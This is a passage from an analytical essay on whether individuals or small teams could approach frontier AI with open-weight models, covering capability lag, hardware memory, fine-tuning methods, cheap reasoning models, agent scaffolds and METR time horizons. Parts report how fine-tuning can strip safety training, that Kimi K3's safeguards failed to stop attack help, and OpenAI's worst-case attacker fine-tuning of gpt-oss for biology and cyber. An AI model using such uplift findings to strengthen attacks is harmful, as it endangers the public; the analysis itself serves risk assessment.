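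Even with sixfold annual progress, frontier capability takes years to reach the smallest budgets. If a level of capability first takes a $1 billion training run and chip prices stay constant, its cost falls to $100 million after 1.3 years, $1 million after 3.9 years and $10,000 after 6.4 years. With threefold annual progress, these waits are 2.1, 6.3 and 10.5 years. The waits also get longer over time because frontier runs grow about fivefold a year. At the sixfold rate, the capability of each year's leading models takes almost a year longer to reach a given budget than that of the previous year's.

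### How far open models lag behind closed ones

A small builder can skip this wait by downloading a model that a larger developer has trained. The cost of running models is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. The remaining delay is the time open models take to match frontier models, which several groups have measured.

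Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by four months on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is generous, because the open model only has to score higher in 5% of statistical resamples. If its score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. An Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 was three months, so by this measure the lag has grown slightly.

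The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared open and closed models on cyber tasks, including attacks on simulated networks. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

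| Models and test | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open models that fit a gaming card, four general benchmarks | Epoch AI, August 2025 | 6–12 months |
| All open models, ECI | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| All open models, ECI | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Leading open models, cyber tasks | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | about 7 months |
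| GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* analyzes both kinds of test and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. At face value, a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight. Part of the difference may arise because people who run private tests sometimes use hosting companies that serve a degraded version of the open model. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so comparisons of released models can understate the lag too.

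Open models also catch up unevenly, which an average hides. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. But DeepSeek published R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, only four months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Copying a known method can be much quicker than matching every skill of a large model.

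How far Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trails the frontier depends on the task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding and agent work that customers pay Anthropic for. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

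### What fits in memory

The best open models are too large for most home computers. To run a model at a reasonable speed, a builder has to keep all its parameters in fast memory, and the space they take is simple to calculate:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually store each parameter in two bytes (16 bits) or one (8 bits). Users can compress it to half a byte (4 bits), usually with some loss of quality.

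| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 31 GB | 16 GB |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 35 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 18 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| Kimi K3 (reported size) | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

A model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, so its parameters can't fill the whole card. On an RTX 5090 gaming card with 32 GB, a 40-billion-parameter model fits comfortably at 4 bits per parameter, where it takes 20 GB, but not at 8 bits, where it takes 40 GB. Kimi K3 would need 44 such cards for its parameters alone. Models made of specialized sub-networks, such as Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This makes them faster but saves no memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

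A hobbyist with a gaming card can run Gemma 4 31B or Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. Epoch AI gives the hosted version of the Qwen model, from February 2026, an ECI score of 145. The frontier reached that level 11 months earlier, in March 2025, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That lag is within the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI found for gaming cards in 2025, though compressing the model to fit may lengthen it slightly. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-V3 fits on a 512 GB Mac Studio, but Kimi K3 would take at least three of those machines. A hobbyist could instead rent three servers with eight H100s each, which together have 1,920 GB of memory. At $2.95 per chip per hour, the servers cost $71 an hour, so $10,000 lasts about six days.

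A small group with $1 million can run those 24 chips for a year for about $620,000. This gives it one copy of Kimi K3, which can work on many requests at once, and leaves $380,000 for everything else.

With $100 million, a small venture could run about 160 such copies for a year, if it found a provider willing to rent it nearly 3,900 H100s. It can run any open-weight model at full precision, but it can't download the closed models that lead on the hardest cyber tasks. It has to pay the developer for access to those, and the developer can monitor its use and cut it off.

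## What fine-tuning a released model can and cannot add

Individuals and small teams that can run an open-weight model can often afford to fine-tune it too. In 2025, several groups reported that a small amount of fine-tuning, costing between about $20 and a few thousand dollars, had made ordinary open models strong at mathematical reasoning. If this also worked for general ability, a hobbyist could download last year's model and cheaply train it to surpass the best current ones. Whether that is plausible depends on where the improvement comes from.

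### Three methods

In supervised fine-tuning, the builder collects prompts and a good response to each. For every token of the response, the software looks up the probability that the model gave to that token, given the prompt and the response so far. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | prompt and response so far)

Fine-tuning takes example prompts paired with good responses and, for each pair, shifts the model's parameters slightly to make the good response more likely. This is the same arithmetic as in pretraining, applied to a small amount of carefully chosen text. It can change a model's personality as easily as its skills, as with Truth Terminal, a fine-tuned model that became a social-media celebrity.

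Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers doesn't need model responses to copy. It needs problems, and a program that can mark the results by comparing a final number with the known answer or by running code against tests. In a common version, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem, and the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The software then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

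advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. It therefore learns least from the problems it finds hardest, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

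Distillation gets around this by using a stronger model as a teacher for the model being trained, the student. The builder gives the problems to the teacher, usually discards the solutions that fail a check, and uses the rest for supervised fine-tuning of the student. The student is therefore trained on worked solutions that it might never have generated by itself.

### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the software has to store several extra numbers for each parameter it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small correction to them. A model stores its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W, the adapted version is

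W' = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67,108,864 parameters. At rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 parameters, about 0.4% as many as W. Their product is a correction with the same dimensions as W, so the builder can add it to W permanently when training ends.

A common setup for full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.07 gigabytes for this one matrix. With LoRA, W takes 2 bytes per parameter and only the small matrices take 16 bytes per parameter, for a total of about 0.14 gigabytes. LoRA reduces computation much less than memory, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. It is also less flexible than full fine-tuning, because at rank 16 it can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions, though that is often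 enough to adjust a skill or a style.

### Low-cost reasoning models

The best-known cheap project, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025), fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family on 1,000 questions with solutions written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 at $2.95 per chip-hour. TinyZero, which a group at Berkeley released the same month, used reinforcement learning alone to teach a small Qwen model to solve a number puzzle, and its developers put the cost at under $30.

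Later in the year, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) at Weibo, the Chinese social-media company, presented VibeThinker-1.5B in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*. They compared their costs with those of DeepScaleR, another Berkeley project. The scores in the table are from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

| Project | Base model | Training | Claimed cost | Result |
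|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 solutions distilled from Gemini | 26 minutes on 16 H100s | AIME 2024: 26.7% to 56.7% |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement learning on a number puzzle | Under $30 | Learned the puzzle |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on maths problems | $4,500 | AIME 2025: 22.7% to 31.5% |
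| VibeThinker-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | $7,800 | AIME 2025: 4.3% to 74.4% |

The 2024 AIME had only 30 problems, and s1 went from solving 8 to 17. Two of the nine additional problems were solved through a trick that involves no training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

VibeThinker's score is more surprising, since DeepSeek-R1, with over 400 times as many parameters, scored 70.0% on the same exam. Xu and colleagues argue that the model can't have memorized the answers, because Alibaba released the base model in September 2024, before the exam took place. The release date means the base model couldn't have seen the exam, but the team assembled the fine-tuning data later. They removed training examples that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, though this filter could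 miss a reworded problem.

In June 2026, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) described their next model in *VibeThinker-3B*. It has 3 billion parameters, and they trained it on solutions from stronger teacher models and then with reinforcement learning. It scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME. On problems from eight programming contests held between late April and the end of May 2026, 123 of its 128 submissions passed, more than for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Few people would choose it over either of those models for general work, so the result also shows that such contests are a poor measure of general ability.

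On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that demand more factual knowledge, VibeThinker-3B scored 70.2%, against 91.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small model can hold the procedures for solving well-defined problems, but that broad knowledge requires more parameters. If they are right, training tiny models cheaply will keep producing specialists. AGI needs both procedures and broad knowledge, so an individual or small team would have to start from a much larger model.

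### How much the base model's developer had already paid for

The claimed costs exclude training the base model. Alibaba has said that it trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training the base model for s1 would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $7 million at $2.95 per H100-hour. The $20 spent on fine-tuning is about 1/350,000 of that. Fine-tuning is a larger share of the cost for VibeThinker-1.5B because its base model is so small. At the same hourly price, pretraining would cost roughly $330,000 and fine-tuning about $11,500.

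These sums exclude the teacher model and most of the work on the data. The s1 team collected 59,029 questions, had Gemini solve all of them, and used other models to help pick the most useful thousand. Picking a thousand at random or by a single criterion gave much worse results, while training on all 59,000 was hardly better than training on the selected thousand. Weibo's $7,800 likewise covers only computing time for the two stages of fine-tuning, at $2 an hour, not the experiments that led to the training method.

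A thousand examples are also unlikely to have taught s1 much mathematics, especially since the team found that only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions in the final set were correct. The examples probably taught the model to write out long solutions and check them, using mathematics it had learned in pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents s1 as part of a larger body of work, gives the same interpretation and describes the ability to reason as "latent in pretrained weights".

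Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but a small group can sometimes still afford it. According to Weibo's comparison, the training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 used 147,000 GPU-hours, worth about $294,000. That is about 5% of the GPU-hours in DeepSeek-V3's final pretraining run. But DeepSeek also had an organized lab's staff and had done its experiments beforehand.

### New ability or greater reliability

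Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. To test this, they give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and compare their pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that solves a problem in only 2% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so a high *k* reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

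*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on single attempts from 26.1% to 42.5% but reduced the share of problems that the model could solve in 256 attempts. The researchers concluded that training had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, while losing some of the rarer ones. A distilled model, by contrast, stayed ahead of its base at every number of attempts.

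One objection is that a base model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, especially when it gets hundreds of chances. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct, and concludes that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. But Yue and colleagues had read some of their base model's solutions, and of the 25 hardest problems it solved in one set of school maths questions, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The sample is small, but lucky guesses probably don't explain most of their result.

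Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen learned in pretraining, so they trained their own small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable but didn't help them solve problems they couldn't already solve. When the training instead used problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally, they improved even on problems of 15 to 20 steps.

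The researchers also tested whether the models could apply the same arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed. When it made up 1%, reinforcement learning worked even on the longest problems. These models had only 100 million parameters, so the exact thresholds may not hold for large ones. The general finding fits how reinforcement learning works, since a model needs some successes before it can learn from them.

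The most recent of these experiments, by Cai and colleagues, used five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of maths problems the models could solve in 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. The researchers then added teacher solutions to 20 problems at the edge of each model's ability before every round of reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share solved was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. A little outside help therefore extended what the models could do, but it had to come from a stronger source.

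A builder who wants to exceed the best existing model has no stronger model to use as a teacher. The builder has to find problems that the model can only just solve, train on them, and repeat with harder ones. Nothing in these experiments rules that out, and Zhang and colleagues recommend such a cycle. But it requires a steady supply of problems with answers that a program can check. *SARL* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck, because many domains have no clear right answer. When someone runs a business or chooses a research project, the results may take months, and even then it is hard to tell which decisions were good.

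Greater reliability may matter more than it sounds. If a program can check the answers, a patient user can get much of the benefit by running the base model 128 times. Without a checker, the user can't tell the one good answer from the 127 bad ones. An autonomous system usually has no checker, and on a long task even a small gain in reliability per step greatly raises its chance of finishing. A builder could therefore make a model considerably more capable as an agent without teaching it anything its base model could never do.

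### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most cheap projects aim at maths scores. The most informative measurement of dangerous abilities comes from OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss before its release in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimates how capable a determined attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity. The assumed attacker had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, with its own reinforcement learning system, using specialist data and web browsing for biology and practice challenges from hacking competitions for cybersecurity.

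The researchers compared the results with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, as Microsoft and Nvidia warn in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, so part of the gain in biology came from answers the model used to withhold.

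Fine-tuning added almost nothing in cybersecurity. gpt-oss's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, which require an attacker to chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from the model managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this kind of work, and more hacking practice didn't fix these weaknesses.

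In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat the other open models of the time (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3), but often by a small margin. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. The team didn't fine-tune the other models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned version fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

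OpenAI was evaluating its own model, which it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolds, so a better attempt might have achieved more. They left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because they thought gpt-oss was far from a dangerous level and that modest fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. This danger is the most relevant of the three to whether a small team could build AGI, but they ran no comparable experiment to test their judgement about it.

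### Less skilled builders and stronger base models

Few small builders could match OpenAI's training system or its staff, so most would probably get less out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. The cheap projects suggest that skill makes a large difference. According to *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, many academic groups had fine-tuned VibeThinker-1.5B's base model and scored well below 20% on the 2024 AIME. VibeThinker scored 80.3%. A published recipe helps, but it may not work on another model. The Weibo team found that a training schedule that had helped its first model damaged its second, which was only twice the size.

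The large gains from cheap fine-tuning also came in models that had received little training in reasoning. The Weibo team still chose a base model from Alibaba's 2024 generation for its 2026 project. Developers now do much of this training before they publish a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which leaves less for a hobbyist to add. Builders have the best chance of a large improvement if they find a useful skill that the developer neglected and that a program can check.

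A stronger base model increases the danger far more than better fine-tuning does. By mid-2026, the best open models matched closed models newer than o3 on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks. OpenAI's verdict on gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do with an open model from 2026. Wallace and colleagues themselves thought that if progress continued at the same pace, even small open models might reach the "High" level. An attacker would then start from a model that is already dangerous, and would probably need much less skill and money than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

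## What an agent loop adds to a released model

Instead of fine-tuning a released model, a builder can run it unchanged in an agent loop. This is the cheapest way to build on one, and hobbyists have been doing it since Auto-GPT came out in 2023.

### One cycle of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges the wrong tax and to fix it. A typical cycle goes like this:

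1. The scaffold puts together a text with the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far, and sends it to the model.
2. The model outputs a short plan and a tool call, for instance a command that runs the shop's automatic tests.
3. The scaffold finds the command in the output and runs it.
4. The command returns an observation. One test expected a tax of $8.25 and got $82.50.
5. The scaffold adds this to the record. If the record has grown too long, it has the model summarize the older parts, or it saves notes to a file.
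6. The scaffold stops if the model has declared the job finished or the budget has run out. Otherwise it returns to step 1, and the model might next open the file that calculates the tax.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, reduces a scaffold to three procedures. One selects what the model sees, another carries out its actions and updates the record, and the third decides when to stop. All three are ordinary code, and a competent programmer can write a basic version in a day. The model has to plan, choose the tool, identify the misplaced decimal point in $82.50, and judge whether the repair worked. If the model misreads the error, the scaffold still carries out the wrong repair.

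Some scaffolds use the model several times per action. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, mostly uses two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe (METR, 2026). ReAct is the plain loop described above. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The software then carries out only the top-rated proposal.

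### How errors compound, and how agents recover

Small error rates add up over a long task. If errors are independent and the agent can't repair them, 98% reliability per step gives it about a 36% chance of finishing 50 steps and a 2% chance of finishing 200. With reliability *p* per step, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to *s* is

n = ln s / ln p

If an agent must get every step right and each step succeeds independently, it has an about even chance of finishing 34 steps at 98% reliability per step, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that improvements too small to notice on short tests can let a model finish much longer tasks.

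Real agents don't fit the formula well, because they can repair some of their mistakes. If an agent errs on 2% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of finishing 200 steps then rises from 2% to 67%.

According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, asking a model to correct its reasoning without outside feedback often doesn't help and can make the answer worse. In one comparison of three models, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to spot.

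A scaffold can supply the missing feedback, as the failed tax test does. It can also make mistakes reversible. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching copies of the agent's record and its working environment, so the agent can return to an earlier point and try again knowing what went wrong. This raised success rates across several models and scaffolds. It works only in an environment the scaffold controls, so it couldn't undo an email the agent had already sent.

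Errors can also lead to further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models the easy task of looking up the number assigned to a word and adding it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this experiment, fell below half within 15 turns. When the researchers planted more mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, and using a larger model didn't fix this.

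Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. In a test of how many steps a model could complete in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. A hobbyist can get this improvement by downloading a newer model, without changing the loop.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly by paying experts to do it, and has an agent attempt the task six times. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would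 need, and agents usually finish several times faster.

The first five values in the table are from METR's January update (METR, 2026). The last is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and was given after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
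| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The horizon grew about ninetyfold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, while METR kept using fairly simple loops. METR did switch to new software for running its agents, but no estimate changed by much more than a third when it tested five models on both systems, so nearly all the growth must have come from the models. Coding tests show the same pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that a minimal scaffold called mini-SWE-agent solved 52.8% of a set of real software problems with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5.

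An agent's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it would be about a third as long if the agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. The real gap is wider. GPT-4's 80% horizon was 37 seconds, about a sixth of its 50% horizon. Before the March correction, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes and its 50% horizon was 14 hours 30 minutes.

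Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and concluded that failure rates fall as a task goes on for both agents and humans, but faster for humans, possibly because they are better at correcting errors. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to drop the assumption of a constant failure rate. He noted that humans would do better on very long tasks than an agent with the same 50% horizon.

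Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one, and attempts equal numbers of both. The average failure rate starts at 5.5% a minute and falls to 1.5% after half an hour because nearly all the attempts still going are on easy tasks, even though the rate for each kind of task hasn't changed. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to separate the two explanations and found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls within a task, though the analysis needs assumptions that the data can't confirm.

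In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A scaffold that simply retries can help with the mixed third, but probably not with the tasks the model always fails.

METR's time-horizon measure stops being reliable at about 16 hours. METR added this warning in May 2026, when it included an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours according to Metavert. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Even for Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from under three hours to over twelve. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones.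 An agent trying to support itself without human help would face mostly messy tasks.

### Johan Land's record on ARC-AGI-2

In February 2026 an independent researcher, working alone with AI assistance, scored higher on ARC-AGI-2, a major reasoning test, than any entry from the companies whose models he was using. Each puzzle in the test uses coloured grids to show a few examples of a hidden rule, and the solver gets two guesses at applying the rule to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the scaffold he used.

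The scaffold first generates up to 29 attempts at a puzzle, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of them closed models. Some attempts use the grids as text, some use a picture, and others produce a program that transforms the grid. If the first eight attempts largely agree, the scaffold skips the rest. It then puts all the attempts, including their reasoning, into one long prompt and gives it to three copies of GPT-5.2 acting as judges. Each judge picks a first choice, worth two points, and a second choice, worth one. The two answers with the most points become the guesses.

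The official results on puzzles that Land had not seen were as follows.

| System | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's scaffold | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a scaffold by the company Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 45.1% | $77.16 |

Land gained 20 percentage points over plain GPT-5.2 at about twenty times the cost. Part of the official cost came from failed calls to OpenAI's overloaded service. His own run on the 120 public puzzles scored 76.1% and cost $2,390 in total, well within a hobbyist's budget.

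The log of that run shows that the scaffold's gain came mostly from finding correct answers that the models could already produce. Of the 167 grids in the puzzles, 144 had at least one correct attempt, and the final system solved 128. The judges did better than a simple majority vote on seven grids, including one where 20 attempts gave one of two wrong answers and only one attempt was right. The judges could also combine parts of failed attempts into a new answer, but this solved only one grid that no single attempt had solved. Land also found that detailed instructions on how to reason made results worse on the hardest puzzles. All of these results come from one kind of puzzle and from single runs, which he couldn't afford to repeat.

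His lead over the companies' models lasted only nine days. ARC Prize announced his result on 3 February, and on 12 February Google released an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6% according to IntuitionLabs. GPT-5.4 Pro followed in March with 83.3%. Scaffolds on newer models scored higher still, and one from Confluence Lab reached 97.9%. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) describes how Gemini 3 had similarly overtaken the earlier scaffolds of two individuals, Pang and Berman, in November 2025. Model upgrades can also add more than a scaffold does. GPT-5.1 had scored 17.6%, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, so moving to GPT-5.2 added 35 points.

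Results without closed models were much lower. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% in the official 2025 competition, where entries could not call commercial models over the internet. That entry cost $0.20 per puzzle, so the comparison is not a fair test of open models. NVIDIA explains that agent methods were too slow for the competition's time limit. The winning team instead used open-weight models beforehand to create practice puzzles, then trained small models on those puzzles.

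### One model in different scaffolds

Companies have put far more work into their coding agents than METR has put into its loops, so METR tested whether it was underestimating the models. It measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared them with the models' time horizons in its own loops, ReAct and Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither product showed a clear advantage, though METR's versions of both had some flaws and people normally use these agents interactively.

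Other comparisons have found effects ranging from almost none to very large. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) tested three scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by at most eight points, but tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. *BankerToolBench* (2026) also found that the choice of scaffold affected running time more than the quality of investment-banking work.

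*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a coding test on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold designed for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. An unsuitable scaffold can evidently waste much of a model's ability, but that doesn't mean better scaffolds can keep adding to it.

The strongest evidence for elaborate scaffolds comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models on general research tasks in ReAct and in two scaffolds with a separate planning stage. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks by 28 points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only about 6 points. Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on the scaffold, but the results didn't support this. The ReAct agents also had a different set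 of web tools, which may explain part of the gap.

### Whether a scaffold can take an open model past the frontier

On some narrow problems, an agent loop can probably help open models match a stronger closed model used alone. Land's system beat every individual model then available, and nothing in its design requires closed models. It needs varied attempts, at least one of them correct, and a good way to pick out the correct one. Land had to rely on GPT-5.2 as the judge, and a builder using a weaker open model would have both weaker attempts and a weaker judge. Anyone with access to the best closed model can also put it in the same scaffold.

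On long, general work, even a scaffold that doubled an open model's time horizon would probably leave it short of the best closed model in a plain loop. METR's January data show the time horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, so such a scaffold would equal about three months of progress, while the best open models trail the frontier by at least four months on most measures. METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex found nothing close to a doubling.

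Starace's results for Opus are weak evidence that elaborate scaffolds may add more as models improve, but a builder may not need one. A plain loop around GPT-4 could rarely finish tasks that take a person more than a few minutes, while similar loops around newer models handle tasks that take hours. If a developer releases a much more capable open model, a hobbyist with a working agent and the hardware to run the new model can switch to it by changing one line in a settings file.

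## Hobbyist agents from ChaosGPT to Moltbook

Hobbyists have been giving agents reckless goals or very wide access since the week after Auto-GPT came out in spring 2023. Most of the builders wanted publicity, art, an experiment or help with their email rather than AGI, and none of their projects came close to it. Still, these projects are the best record we have of how people outside the large companies treat an agent they can download and run as they like.

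### ChaosGPT and BabyAGI

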